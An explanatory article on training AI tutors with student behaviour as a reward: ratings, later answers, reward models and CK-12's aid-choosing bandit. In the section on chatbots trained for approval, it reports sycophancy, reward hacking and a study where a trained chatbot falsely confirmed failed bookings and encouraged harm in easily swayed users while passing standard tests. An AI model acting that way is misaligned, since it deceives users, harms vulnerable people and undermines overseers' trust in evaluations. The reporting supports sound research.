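# Student interaction data as a reward signal for AI tutors: uses and risks

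## How an AI tutor can be trained on its students' behaviour

An AI tutor is a language model, or a system built on one, that helps a student work through a subject in dialogue. Systems such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo already reach millions of students. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) found that current tutors tend to rely on a general model's default behaviour and a well-written prompt, and only sometimes on fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights for a particular job.

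The operator of an AI tutor can turn what students do after each reply into a reward signal, the number that training is meant to raise. Most research on AI tutors still does not train the tutor on any signal. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, coded 88 studies of language-model tutors and found that 15 optimised the tutor for teaching.

### One exchange and the record it leaves

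Take an invented example. A thirteen-year-old is solving 3(x − 4) = 18 and enters 22/3. The tutor holds back the correction and asks which terms in the bracket the 3 multiplies. She writes "both, so 3x − 12", and forty seconds after the tutor's question she enters 10, which is right. She taps a thumbs-up. The next question is 5(x + 2) = 35, and she gets that right too, with no help. The interaction log now holds:

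- her message and the tutor's question, word for word, with the time of each
- the first answer, 22/3, and the corrected one, 10
- the forty seconds in between
- the thumbs-up
- the answer to the next question, and the fact that she asked for no hint
- a note her teacher adds that evening: good question, but she never explained why the 4 gets multiplied as well
- six weeks later, her score on a class test with two equations of this kind

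Some tutoring platforms already record sessions in detail. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a Python course in ten Taipei high schools on a platform that stored every chat message, code edit and submission with its time. Researchers can then calculate further measures from such logs. Those in *Predicting Long-Term Student Outcomes from Short-Term EdTech Log Data* (Gao, Leon and colleagues, 2024) included the number of attempts per problem, answers given within two seconds (probably guesses) and pauses of more than five minutes.

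### From the log to the next version of the tutor

Developers use a record like this in a loop. They collect it, clean it, score it, train the tutor on the score and release the result, whose conversations then fill the next log. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of such a loop, which CK-12, a US non-profit that offers free online courses, has run on about a million students. When a student gets a science question wrong, CK-12's system, which is not a chatbot, shows one of several aids that people wrote beforehand (a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, a few definitions). The system is trained to choose which aid to show.

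Between August 2022 and May 2023, the system chose aids at random, giving help more than 23.8 million times. The team removed sessions with fewer than five questions, repeat attempts at the same topic, and cases where the student had asked for a hint before answering. It kept only questions with at least 100 cases per aid. It scored each remaining case as 0.4 times the result of the student's second try (1 if right, 0 if wrong) plus 0.6 times an estimate of the student's ability over the whole session. Training then selected the aid with the highest average score for each question. The team compared this policy with random choice in 166,000 live sessions, found that students did significantly better with it, and put it into daily use.

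Whoever designs the scoring step decides what counts as good teaching, because the data don't determine the weights 0.4 and 0.6. For the algebra exchange, a designer could just as well score the thumbs-up, the corrected answer, the teacher's note or the test, and each choice would produce a somewhat different tutor.

CK-12 could average the results for each hint because it showed the same hint hundreds of times. A language model writes a new reply nearly every time, so its replies can't be averaged this way. One solution is to have the system choose from a small set of prompts. *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Dutch high-school students on a platform of the company Futurewhiz. A small network picked one of 20 written teaching prompts for each conversation, and the team updated the network from each day's logs. In 80 percent of cases the network used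 the prompt it rated highest, and in the rest it sampled among the prompts to keep collecting data on the others. The chatbot's weights did not change. The same was true in Taipei, where the learning algorithm chose only the difficulty of the next problem.

The other way is to train a second model to predict the score of a reply nobody has seen.

### Testing, imitating and rewarding

"We use your data to improve our service" can mean at least three things, which differ considerably in how the data affects the model.

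A company may use student data only to test a change to its tutor, giving different versions to different students and having people decide based on the results. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a 2025 report, describes one such test, a trial in UK classrooms of LearnLM, Google's model for education. Students were 5.5 percentage points more likely to apply what they had learned to a new topic after a supervised session with LearnLM than after a session with a human tutor. The interval ran from −1.4 to +12.4, so LearnLM may have had no advantage. The trial did not use students' behaviour to update the model's weights.

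A company can also use supervised fine-tuning to train its model to imitate logged dialogues. The model gets a conversation up to the tutor's turn, and training raises the probability it assigns to the tutor's actual words. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) drew on 100,000 hours of one-to-one human tutoring in this way, using transcribed and anonymised sessions and excluding people who had opted out. In conversations with a simulated student, the resulting model doubled the student's share of the talking.

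Plain imitation makes no use of the student's reaction, so the thumbs-up, the corrected answer and the test score in the algebra log have no effect on the training. It also copies a tutor's weak replies along with the good ones. In *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model to imitate human tutors in a set of maths dialogues, and had GPT-4o grade the replies for teaching quality on a ten-point scale. The human tutors scored 6.97, the model before this training 7.20, and the model after it 4.73.

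The remaining use is to train the tutor to get the desired reaction from students. The tutor writes its own replies, and training makes the kind that scores well more likely, even if no human tutor has ever written anything like it. A child's click or answer therefore helps determine how the model's weights change. General chat products have taken this approach further than tutors have. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a model to predict which replies would get a "Love" reaction from users and made that prediction part of the reward.

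Behavioural signals can also guide training without serving as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a training loop for a chat product, used predicted thumbs-ups to help rank candidate replies to the same message, as a step in selecting examples for the model to imitate. It did not use them as a direct reward because they invited reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose.

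### From reactions to a reward

A reward model is a model that predicts the score a reply would get, so that nobody has to judge each reply by hand. Usually it is itself a language model with a final layer that puts out a single number. The standard way to train one, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, starts from pairs of replies and a record of which one a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the scores to the preference:

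P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))

Here x is the conversation so far, a and b are two possible next replies, r(x, a) and r(x, b) are the reward model's scores for them, e is the constant 2.718…, and P is the probability that a person picks a over b. P depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, P is one half. If a scores 2.0 and b scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and P is about 82 percent. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

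Tutoring logs seldom contain pairs of replies to compare. The girl in the example saw one question from the tutor and gave it a thumbs-up, so there is no record of how she would have reacted to a different question. A designer can show students two replies side by side, which interrupts the lesson, or train a model to predict the reaction to a single reply, as Meta did.

Once there is a reward model r, reinforcement learning changes the tutor so that its replies score higher, while a penalty holds it near its starting point:

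maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

π is the tutor being trained, represented by the probabilities it gives to all possible replies, and y is a reply drawn from π in the conversation x. E is the average over many conversations and replies. π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s, and is zero when the two are identical. β is a positive number that the designer sets. A larger β keeps the tutor closer to π₀, which leaves less room for changes that increase the reward.

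The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for replies similar to the old tutor's. It was trained on students' reactions to such replies. Its scores for very different replies are guesses, and optimising for high scores will tend to favour replies whose scores are too high.

Lambert notes that the usual version of this set-up treats a conversation and a single reply as a complete episode, so the reply has no influence on what the model sees next. This assumption fits tutoring badly, because a tutor's question influences what the student writes next, and its value may show three turns or six weeks later.

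### Performance and learning

The designers of the CK-12 system told Schmucker and colleagues that they wanted students' knowledge and engagement to grow. Logs record neither, so the team drew up seven measures that could be taken from them, such as the second try at a question or the student's self-reported confidence. These measures are proxies, meaning easily measured quantities that stand in for the ones that matter. A reward model adds a second proxy, since it predicts the thumbs-up or correct answer that is itself a proxy for learning.

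Learning here means a lasting ability that students can use without help and apply to new problems. This definition follows *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), which distinguishes learning from performance. Performance is what can be observed during practice or right after it. *Mental Model of Human Learning* (Pan and Bjork, 2020) describes two parts of learning: retention, which keeps knowledge available over weeks, months and years, and transfer, which is the use of that knowledge in situations unlike those of the lesson.

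By this standard, the corrected answer, 10, counts as performance, and the student had help producing it. The next question is better evidence of learning because the student had no hint, but it came minutes later and had the same form. The class test comes closest to measuring learning, but its two equations are of the familiar kind, so it tests retention more than transfer.

Performance during practice can be a misleading measure of learning. Soderstrom and Bjork review evidence that practising one thing over and over usually raises scores during practice, while spacing the practice out usually improves later retention. The conditions that produce the most errors in training are often the ones that produce the most learning. In a 1929 experiment by Krueger, people studied word lists until they could recall every word. Some stopped there, while others continued for as many trials again and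 remembered more on tests up to 28 days later. Those extra trials produced no visible progress, so a reward for improvement in practice would have given them no credit. A tutor trained on practice scores can therefore learn to avoid the difficulties that help students learn, and more practice data would only strengthen that tendency.

### Fast signals and slow ones

The signals from the algebra exchange, together with two that other platforms use, line up roughly by how long they take to arrive.

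| Signal | Arrives after | How many there are | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | seconds | as many as students bother to give | the student's opinion |
| Second try at the same question | under a minute | one per wrong answer | performance just after help |
| Next question on the same skill | minutes | several per session | unaided performance |
| Result of the whole session | up to an hour or so | one per session | performance, partly with help |
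| Teacher's note | hours or days | few | an expert's opinion |
| Class test | weeks | one per student and topic | retention, some transfer |
| End-of-year exam | months | one per student | retention and transfer |

Slower signals are not necessarily better, since a teacher's note arrives late and is still an opinion. But the signals that come closest to measuring learning are all among the slowest, and they are very scarce. In data from MATHia, a maths program for US schools, Gao and colleagues had an average of 8,738 logged events per student over the year, but only one state test score. The Taipei trial produced one final exam score for each of the 770 students in its analysis. Those scores were enough for Chung and colleagues to compare two ways of choosing practice problems, but they could hardly show which of a student's many exchanges with the chatbot had helped.

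Adak and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma. A model can learn easily from frequent rewards but can also game them, while delayed outcomes are closer to learning but much noisier. At CK-12, noise was a problem even within a single session. When Schmucker and colleagues chose hints by their effect on session-level measures, the choices often failed to hold up on new data because those measures vary so much from student to student. For the average question, choosing by the second try worked better, even when the aim was to improve the whole session. The team therefore let a statistical test decide for each question, using the combined score where there was enough data and the second try elsewhere. They used the second try for many questions because it was easier to estimate, so its use there doesn't show that it measures learning better.

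A tutor might be trained on a prediction of its students' exam scores. Gao and colleagues could account for about 40 percent of the variation in later test scores from the first three to five hours of logs, both for a reading game in Uganda and for iReady, a US maths program. A test taken beforehand accounted for about as much in Uganda and about two thirds in the US. The share of problems a student solves was among the best predictors, but a tutor could raise the share by giving answers away. The prediction held for students whose software was not optimised to raise that share.

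Testing a student after every conversation is practical when the student is simulated. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) rewards a tutor for what a simulated student can do alone after the conversation. The simulated student is a frozen language model, and the paper notes that it lacks a human learner's working memory, feelings and developmental misconceptions.

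## Students' ratings as a reward

Students can give a rating without a test, answer key or teacher, by tapping thumbs up or down, picking a number of stars or adding a heart. They also show approval unprompted, by writing "thanks", carrying on with the session or coming back the next day. Developers have to convert these signals into labels or comparisons before they can train a tutor on them, and this conversion causes some of the problems with ratings.

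### From a tap to a training label

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings take the least work to use. The developer stores the conversation so far, the tutor's reply, and a 1 for thumbs-up or a 0 for thumbs-down, then trains a reward model to predict the probability of a 1. Star ratings need a cut-off to convert them to 1s and 0s, and if four and five stars both count as 1, the training data no longer distinguishes between them.

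*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a model trained to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart from the user. Hearts had no negative counterpart, so Meta's researchers counted every reply without one as a 0. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 percent of replies, so a model could be right about 99.9 percent of the time by always predicting no heart. The researchers therefore assembled a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10 percent. A reply that a user liked but didn't mark still gets the same 0 as one that made the user angry.

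Some methods train the chatbot directly on ratings, without a reward model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used one of these, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The method uses single replies rated thumbs up or thumbs down, and adjusts the chatbot's weights to make approved replies more probable and disapproved ones less probable.

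Implied approval needs more interpretation. Meta's researchers considered whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day. They chose hearts partly because hearts were associated with users coming back. When a new user's first-day share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. This test is sensible for a company that wants to keep its users, but it doesn't show that the chatbot helped them.

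A long tutoring session can mean that the student is absorbed or lost. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) studied one-hour tutoring sessions for the GRE, an entrance exam for US graduate schools. In 1,137 maths sessions with AI tutors, students who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right gained more on the test. In 998 verbal sessions, neither link was statistically significant. The verbal students wrote fewer but longer messages, so a reward for the number of messages would mean different things in two parts of the same exam.

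### How a small preference grows

Suppose many students are stuck on the same equation. Some get reply A, which gives the solution with every line of working, and others get reply B, a hint about which step to check. Students give a thumbs-up in 80 of 100 ratings for A and 60 of 100 ratings for B. The next day, the students try a similar equation alone, and 45 percent of those who got A solve it, compared with 60 percent of those who got B.

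A reward model of the usual kind gives each reply a score r, and the predicted chance of a thumbs-up is 1 / (1 + e^(−r)). The score that fits the data is therefore the logarithm of thumbs-up divided by thumbs-down:

r(A) = ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39
r(B) = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41

The difference is 0.98, which in the Bradley–Terry formula means A would beat B in about 73 percent of direct comparisons. The calculation doesn't use the next day's results.

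The developer trains the tutor on these scores, with the usual penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. If training reaches the optimum, it multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β). Suppose the tutor initially gave the answer 20 percent of the time and a hint the rest of the time.

| | Before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that give the answer | 20% | 64% | 93% |
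| Thumbs-up, as a share of ratings | 64% | 73% | 79% |
| Students who solve a similar equation alone the next day | 57% | 50% | 46% |

The ratings improve while learning gets worse, and a moderate preference among students becomes something the tutor acts on almost every time. The students in the example rated honestly, since those who got the answer had been stuck and no longer were.

If the same pattern holds across many problems besides this equation, the reward model will give higher scores to replies with complete working and a final value than to replies that end in a question, even on problems no student has rated.

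### What Berkeley students called helpful

Some evidence on whether students rate answers above hints comes from CS61A, an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, with about 1,000 students a semester. When a student's code failed a test, a tutor built on GPT-4 commented on the code, and the student could resubmit as often as they liked.

In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 10,235 submissions to ten problems that the course set in both autumn 2024 and autumn 2025. The submissions came from 681 students in 2024 and 958 in 2025. The 2024 tutor used the problem, the student's code and the test results. The 2025 tutor also picked likely misconceptions from an instructor-written list and aimed its comment at those.

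Students could rate each comment, and did so for about 38 percent of the sampled submissions. That is an enormous rate next to Meta's 0.1 percent, but it still leaves out many students: in 2024 all the ratings came from 274 of the 681. The scale had five options:

- 5: helpful, all fixed
- 4: helpful, not all fixed
- 3: not helpful, but made sense
- 2: not helpful and did not make sense
- 1: misleading or wrong

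The top option depends on the state of the code. A student who pasted in a corrected line and understood nothing could truthfully choose it, but not one who had grasped recursion and still had a failing test. A tutor rewarded on this five-point scale would earn an extra point for getting the program repaired. None of the options mentions learning, and Niousha and colleagues don't claim that the ratings measure it.

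The team counted ratings of 4 and 5 as "helpful" and looked for what predicted that label. They used GPT-4.1 to judge each comment on eight aspects of teaching quality, such as whether it located the mistake and whether it withheld the answer. GPT-4.1 also compared the student's code before and after the comment to judge whether each sentence had influenced the edit and, if so, whether the student had applied it correctly.

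Students were more likely to rate a comment helpful if they had used it. The odds of a "helpful" rating were about 1.5 times as high when every sentence in the comment had influenced the student's next edit as when none had. Using the advice correctly raised the odds by up to about another 20 percent. When all the measures were included in one model, comments that offered guidance were more likely to be rated helpful, and comments that identified the mistake were less likely. The researchers think students want to know what to do next and are less pleased to hear only what is wrong.

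Even together, though, these measures explain little of why students chose "helpful". Pseudo-R² measures how much a model's predictors improve its fit, from 0 for no improvement to 1 for a perfect model. It was 0.0048 for teaching quality, 0.0047 for students' behaviour and 0.0064 for both together. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* presents behaviour as the stronger correlate of perceived helpfulness. The coefficients for behaviour are steadier, but the two sets of measures fit about equally well overall.

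The data from the course are inconclusive on whether revealing the answer earns better ratings. Students correctly applied more of the advice when a comment revealed the answer (68 percent against 51 in 2024, and 79 against 53 in 2025), probably because they copied it. They also rated these comments higher, but the difference could be due to chance. The tutors revealed the answer in only 6 percent of comments in 2024 and 0.35 percent in 2025, which left few such comments to compare with the rest.

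### Feeling of learning

Students have rated human teachers for much longer than they have rated AI tutors. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) tested whether students in introductory physics at Harvard could tell how much they had learned. The researchers compared active classes, where students worked in groups and got feedback from the instructor, with lectures by experienced and highly rated instructors. The content and handouts were identical.

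In the twelfth week, the researchers randomly assigned half of the students to each kind of class, then swapped the halves for the next topic. They repeated the procedure the following semester, according to TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are*. At the end of each class, students rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture", then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions.

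The Harvard Gazette reported that students felt they had learned more from the lectures but scored higher after the active classes. In interviews, some said that the active classes seemed disjointed and that they worried nobody would correct their mistakes, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. A tutor that responds with a hint could draw both complaints.

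Not every group of students misjudges in this way. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised crossover trial, medical students felt that they learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that more advanced students may be better judges of their own learning. A survey of other courses, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, is consistent with the Harvard result. In classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5 percent of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in classes with little. If experience explains the difference, ratings from schoolchildren, who are among the main users of AI tutors, deserve the least trust.

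Universities use end-of-course ratings to decide whom to hire and promote, so researchers have checked for decades whether students learn more from highly rated teachers. In the best studies, researchers take a course with many sections that have different teachers but the same final exam, and correlate the sections' average ratings with their average exam scores. An influential review by Peter Cohen in 1981 put the correlation at 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

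Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, traced that figure to small studies. One study had five sections and a correlation of about 0.9, and another had eight sections and a correlation of −0.94. With so few sections, only a very large correlation is statistically significant, and journals prefer significant results. In a 2009 review, Dennis Clayson found a correlation of 0.33 when he weighted every study equally, but 0.13 when he gave larger studies more weight. When Uttl and colleagues analysed all the multisection studies they could find, no significant correlation remained.

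If ratings are unrelated to learning, a reward based on them pushes a tutor in directions that have nothing to do with learning. Carrell and West's (2010) *Does Professor Quality Matter?* suggests that such a reward could also harm learning. The study used records from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and requires them to take a fixed sequence of follow-on courses. Student evaluations predicted grades in the professor's own course but were poor predictors of grades in later courses. The published version presents evidence that the professors best at raising current grades taught in ways that improved their evaluations but harmed their students' results in more advanced courses.

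All of this concerns human teachers and whole classes or courses. A student rating one reply from an AI tutor has less information but is judging something much smaller, and may find it easier to spot a bad hint than to estimate a semester's progress.

### AI tutors, rated and tested

Several experiments from 2026 collected both ratings and results for AI tutors. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, to one of two tutors for three lab sessions. The Socratic tutor replied with questions that led students to reason towards a solution. The prompt-refinement tutor made students improve their request, offered rewritten versions, and then answered.

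The first two sessions showed no difference in learning. In the third, with 66 students, the Socratic group improved by 0.72 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread) more from the test before the lab to the test after it. But students rated the prompt-refinement tutor about half an SD higher for helping them learn. That tutor took less effort to use, and students pasted in 17 of its 35 suggested prompts unchanged.

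The Socratic group started the third session about half an SD behind, so part of its learning gain may just be a return to its normal level. It finished only about 0.2 SD ahead, according to the fitted model. Even so, the ratings did not indicate even a small Socratic advantage.

In another trial, students liked the Socratic tutor best and also learned the most from it. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, recruited 400 American adults who could not write an equation for the fencing around a field. After each of three practice problems, participants got one of four kinds of feedback: the correct equation alone, the equation with a standard explanation, an added explanation of their own error, or a chat with a Socratic tutor.

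On test questions that extended the practised ones, the Socratic group scored 0.24 SD higher than the two groups that read explanations, but it had no such advantage on the other questions. Participants also rated the Socratic feedback 0.34 SD more helpful and found the session less frustrating, although it took 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other groups. The researchers had predicted no gain in learning and a greater sense of effort.

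A difference between the two Socratic tutors may explain their ratings. EPFL's tutor asked questions throughout. The tutor in the fencing trial led participants to a correct equation after 64 percent of their errors, and gave them the equation if they had not reached it after six replies. Participants who resolved more of their errors were less frustrated and more interested. Students may be happy with Socratic questions when these lead to an answer.

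People can rate one kind of help more highly than another without learning measurably more from it. In the fencing trial, participants rated the three kinds of feedback that explained the answer as 0.45 SD more helpful than the bare equation, but the explanations did not reliably raise their test scores. In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), people learned equally well from AI feedback and from fixed feedback by educators, but found the AI feedback clearer, more motivating and more satisfying. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026), programmers rated a general-purpose AI as more helpful than a tool that only gave guidance, but the software tests they wrote with the general-purpose AI did not cover significantly more of the requirements. Neither tool consistently improved what participants thought they knew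 about testing.

A reward built on those ratings would have picked a winner in each case, although the outcomes gave no reason to.

### Chatbots trained for approval

Those experiments compared finished tutors. A rating is more likely to mislead when it is used to train a tutor, because training reinforces whatever raises the rating, including behavior that no designer thought of.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model flattering and far too agreeable. OpenAI later said that several changes had probably combined to cause this, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had found the model's manner slightly off, but OpenAI released it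 because its other tests had looked good and users in a small live trial had seemed to like it.

Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, by agreeing with their opinions, praising their work or playing down their mistakes. In a tutor, it could be as mild as calling a wrong method "nearly there". The student would enjoy hearing that more than a correction, and a thumbs-up would reward the tutor for saying it.

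Meta's researchers tested the effect by training three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then gave each version at least a million live prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7 percent at a weight of 0.1. At 0.3 they rose by 28 percent, from about 0.10 to 0.13 percent of messages. The helpfulness score fell by 4 and 16 percent, respectively.

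The replies had become more cheerful, with more exclamation marks and more goodbyes. Users often leave a heart as they close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 percent to 2.8 percent at the high weight, and in some conversations the chatbot said it turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. These questions were mostly offers of further help, not teaching questions, but a tutor that learned to close conversations would lose its main way of finding out what a student thinks.

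Inaccuracy in the reward model can't fully explain why training on it made the chatbot less helpful. The model predicted approval very well. Over ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

Williams and colleagues studied what happens when some users are easier to win over than others. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings, including therapy-like conversations and a booking service. When the booking tool failed, users gave bad ratings to a chatbot that admitted it, and the trained chatbot learned to report that the booking had gone through. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted that encouragement.

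The team then made only 2 percent of the therapy users easy to sway, with background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other 98 percent gave good ratings only to sound advice. Training still produced the harmful replies, but almost only for the 2 percent. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because the tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

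Countermeasures only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. The team also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of the trip.

No real people took part, and the researchers designed the users to reward bad behaviour. But the targeting result requires only a few users whose approval is easy to get, and some sign in the text of who they are. Conversations with a tutor contain plenty of signs. A student who writes "just tell me if it's right" in every session is easy to recognise, and is probably also easy to please with a quick yes.

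### What ratings are good for

Students do notice when a tutor is wrong. In StudentBench, they could press a button to dispute the answer to a practice problem. They disputed about 11 percent of the maths answers from GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate of any AI tutor in the study. Northcutt and colleagues also had expert human tutors compare the practice problems that the AI tutors wrote. The AI tutors whose problems the experts preferred tended to get fewer disputes, with a rank correlation of 0.71 in maths. The dispute button works better than asking students for an overall impression, perhaps because they are judging something narrow that they have just had reason to think about.

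Complaints can also point developers to a tutor's limits. Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, followed 309 students through a semester with an AI tutor in a cybersecurity course at Arizona State University. The students liked having help at any hour but found the tutor less useful as the material got harder. Their complaint is plausibly accurate, since the tutor ran on GPT-4o and had no access to the solutions.

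Students don't simply want answers, either. In the cybersecurity course, they asked outright for the solution in only 3.5 percent of 142,526 messages. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), 3.0 percent of 330 students said they wanted a tutor to give the correct answer directly, and more than half wrote that it should never do so.

But those 330 students were calmly describing an ideal tutor, whereas students give a reply a thumbs up or down while they are stuck. In the cybersecurity course, students asked for the solution in 26 percent of the conversations that tended to begin in confusion, compared with 12 percent of those that tended to begin with a focused question. A developer who wants students' considered view of good teaching might do better to ask between sessions than after each reply.

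The best argument for paying attention to approval is that students can ignore a tutor they don't like. Asher and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo by Oreopoulos and Low in 18 US middle schools. Nearly every student tried it, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised. Students engaged with it in 17 percent of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Gains on standardised tests were small, at 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year. Better teaching in the replies could not have helped in sessions where students didn't open the chat.

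So a developer has reason to keep ratings in the training loop, though not as the thing to maximise. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes a system that adapts a tutor's style to the choices of simulated students. It recommends combining preferences with measures of learning, because the style a student prefers may not be the one that teaches best. Meta's researchers suggest rewarding hearts only for replies that already score high on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores together. In a tutor, a measure of learning would replace helpfulness, and ratings would decide only between replies that do well on it. The tutor would then be rewarded for giving a friendly hint rather than a curt one, but not for giving a friendly answer when a hint would teach more.

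## Students' later answers as a reward

Developers who want to prioritize learning over ratings need a way to measure learning. One candidate is the answers students give after getting help, which practice platforms already collect and mark. A tutor's friendly tone won't make a wrong answer correct.

Two organisations have published detailed accounts of improving a tutor this way. At CK-12, an algorithm uses students' later answers to choose which aid students see. Khan Academy, a US non-profit, uses these answers to compare versions of its chatbot, Khanmigo, and people decide which version to keep.

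### How CK-12's system chooses an aid

In a CK-12 practice session, the software picks questions close to the student's level until she has ten correct answers or the questions run out. After a wrong first answer she sees one aid and tries again. Most questions have between three and seven options, drawn from this list:

- a hint of one or two sentences, or a picture
- a paragraph from the lesson
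- definitions of keywords in the question
- the removal of one answer option
- the first letter of the answer, if the student has to type it
- no help, just another try

Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of machines, doesn't know which pays best on average, and can find out only by playing. At CK-12 every question has its own row of machines. Each aid is a machine, and the payout r is a score based on what the student does afterwards. For each question q, Schmucker and colleagues used the rule

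a*(q) = argmax over a of E[r | q, a]

E[r | q, a] is the average score of students who got question q wrong and then saw aid a. "Argmax" picks a*(q), the aid with the highest average. Everyone who gets q wrong sees that same aid.

A bandit algorithm normally has to keep balancing use of the best option so far against trying others that might be better. CK-12 instead chose aids at random for months, then followed a fixed rule. Random choice makes the aids' averages comparable. If students had picked their own aid, those who were struggling might have opened the long paragraph more often, which would have lowered its average because of who read it.

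### Seven ways to score what happens next

Schmucker and colleagues developed the seven measures with CK-12's subject experts. They calculated the correlations between the measures among students who faced the same question, so that differences in difficulty would not distort the results.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with the ability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reattempt correctness | whether the second try at the same question is right | 0.27 |
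| Ability estimate | level shown by first answers across the whole lesson | – |
| Session success | whether the student reaches ten correct answers | 0.35 |
| Future correct rate | share of later questions right at the first try | 0.64 |
| Next question correct | whether the very next question is right | 0.36 |
| Future response time | average seconds per later question, capped at 60 | 0.23 |
| Confidence | the student's own rating from 1 to 3 at the end | very low |

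The ability estimate comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests. In the version CK-12 uses, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−s(θ − b)))

θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty, s sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty, and c is the chance of a lucky guess. On a question with c = 0.25, a student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5 percent chance of being right. The software looks for the θ that best explains the student's first answers.

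θ excludes second tries, so an aid can't raise it by giving away the answer to the current question. But θ includes answers the student gave before seeing the aid, which add noise because the aid could not have affected them.

The reward R gives reattempt correctness a weight of 0.4 and the ability estimate a weight of 0.6. The designers hoped that the first would keep students engaged by getting them through the question, and that the second would favour help they could use elsewhere in the session. Reattempt correctness barely predicted whether a student got the next question right (a correlation of only 0.04), which suggests why the designers wanted both measures. The weak correlation doesn't prove that the student learned nothing, because the next question may cover a different point in the same topic.

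### One question about membrane proteins

One of the biology questions is about proteins in cell membranes. Its two hints define the prefix "mono-" as single or alone and "integral" as essential or necessary to make whole. The lesson paragraph says that transmembrane proteins span the entire membrane, while integral monotopic proteins attach to it from only one side. The keyword aid defines "cytoplasm" and "protein". Between 872 and 986 students saw each option.

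| Aid | Reattempt correctness | Ability estimate | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.313 | −0.167 | 0.025 |
| "Mono-" hint | 0.693 | 0.195 | 0.394 |
| "Integral" hint | 0.255 | −0.219 | −0.029 |
| Lesson paragraph | 0.774 | 0.088 | 0.363 |
| Keyword definitions | 0.259 | −0.228 | −0.033 |

Students do best on their second try after seeing the paragraph, but the "mono-" hint is associated with a higher ability estimate and reward. Schmucker and colleagues' interpretation is that a student who learns what a prefix means may be able to use it on other questions.

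The winner depends on the weights, and the paragraph would have won if the second try had a weight above about 0.57. Schmucker and colleagues chose 0.4 with CK-12's experts after examining how different weights traded one measure against the other.

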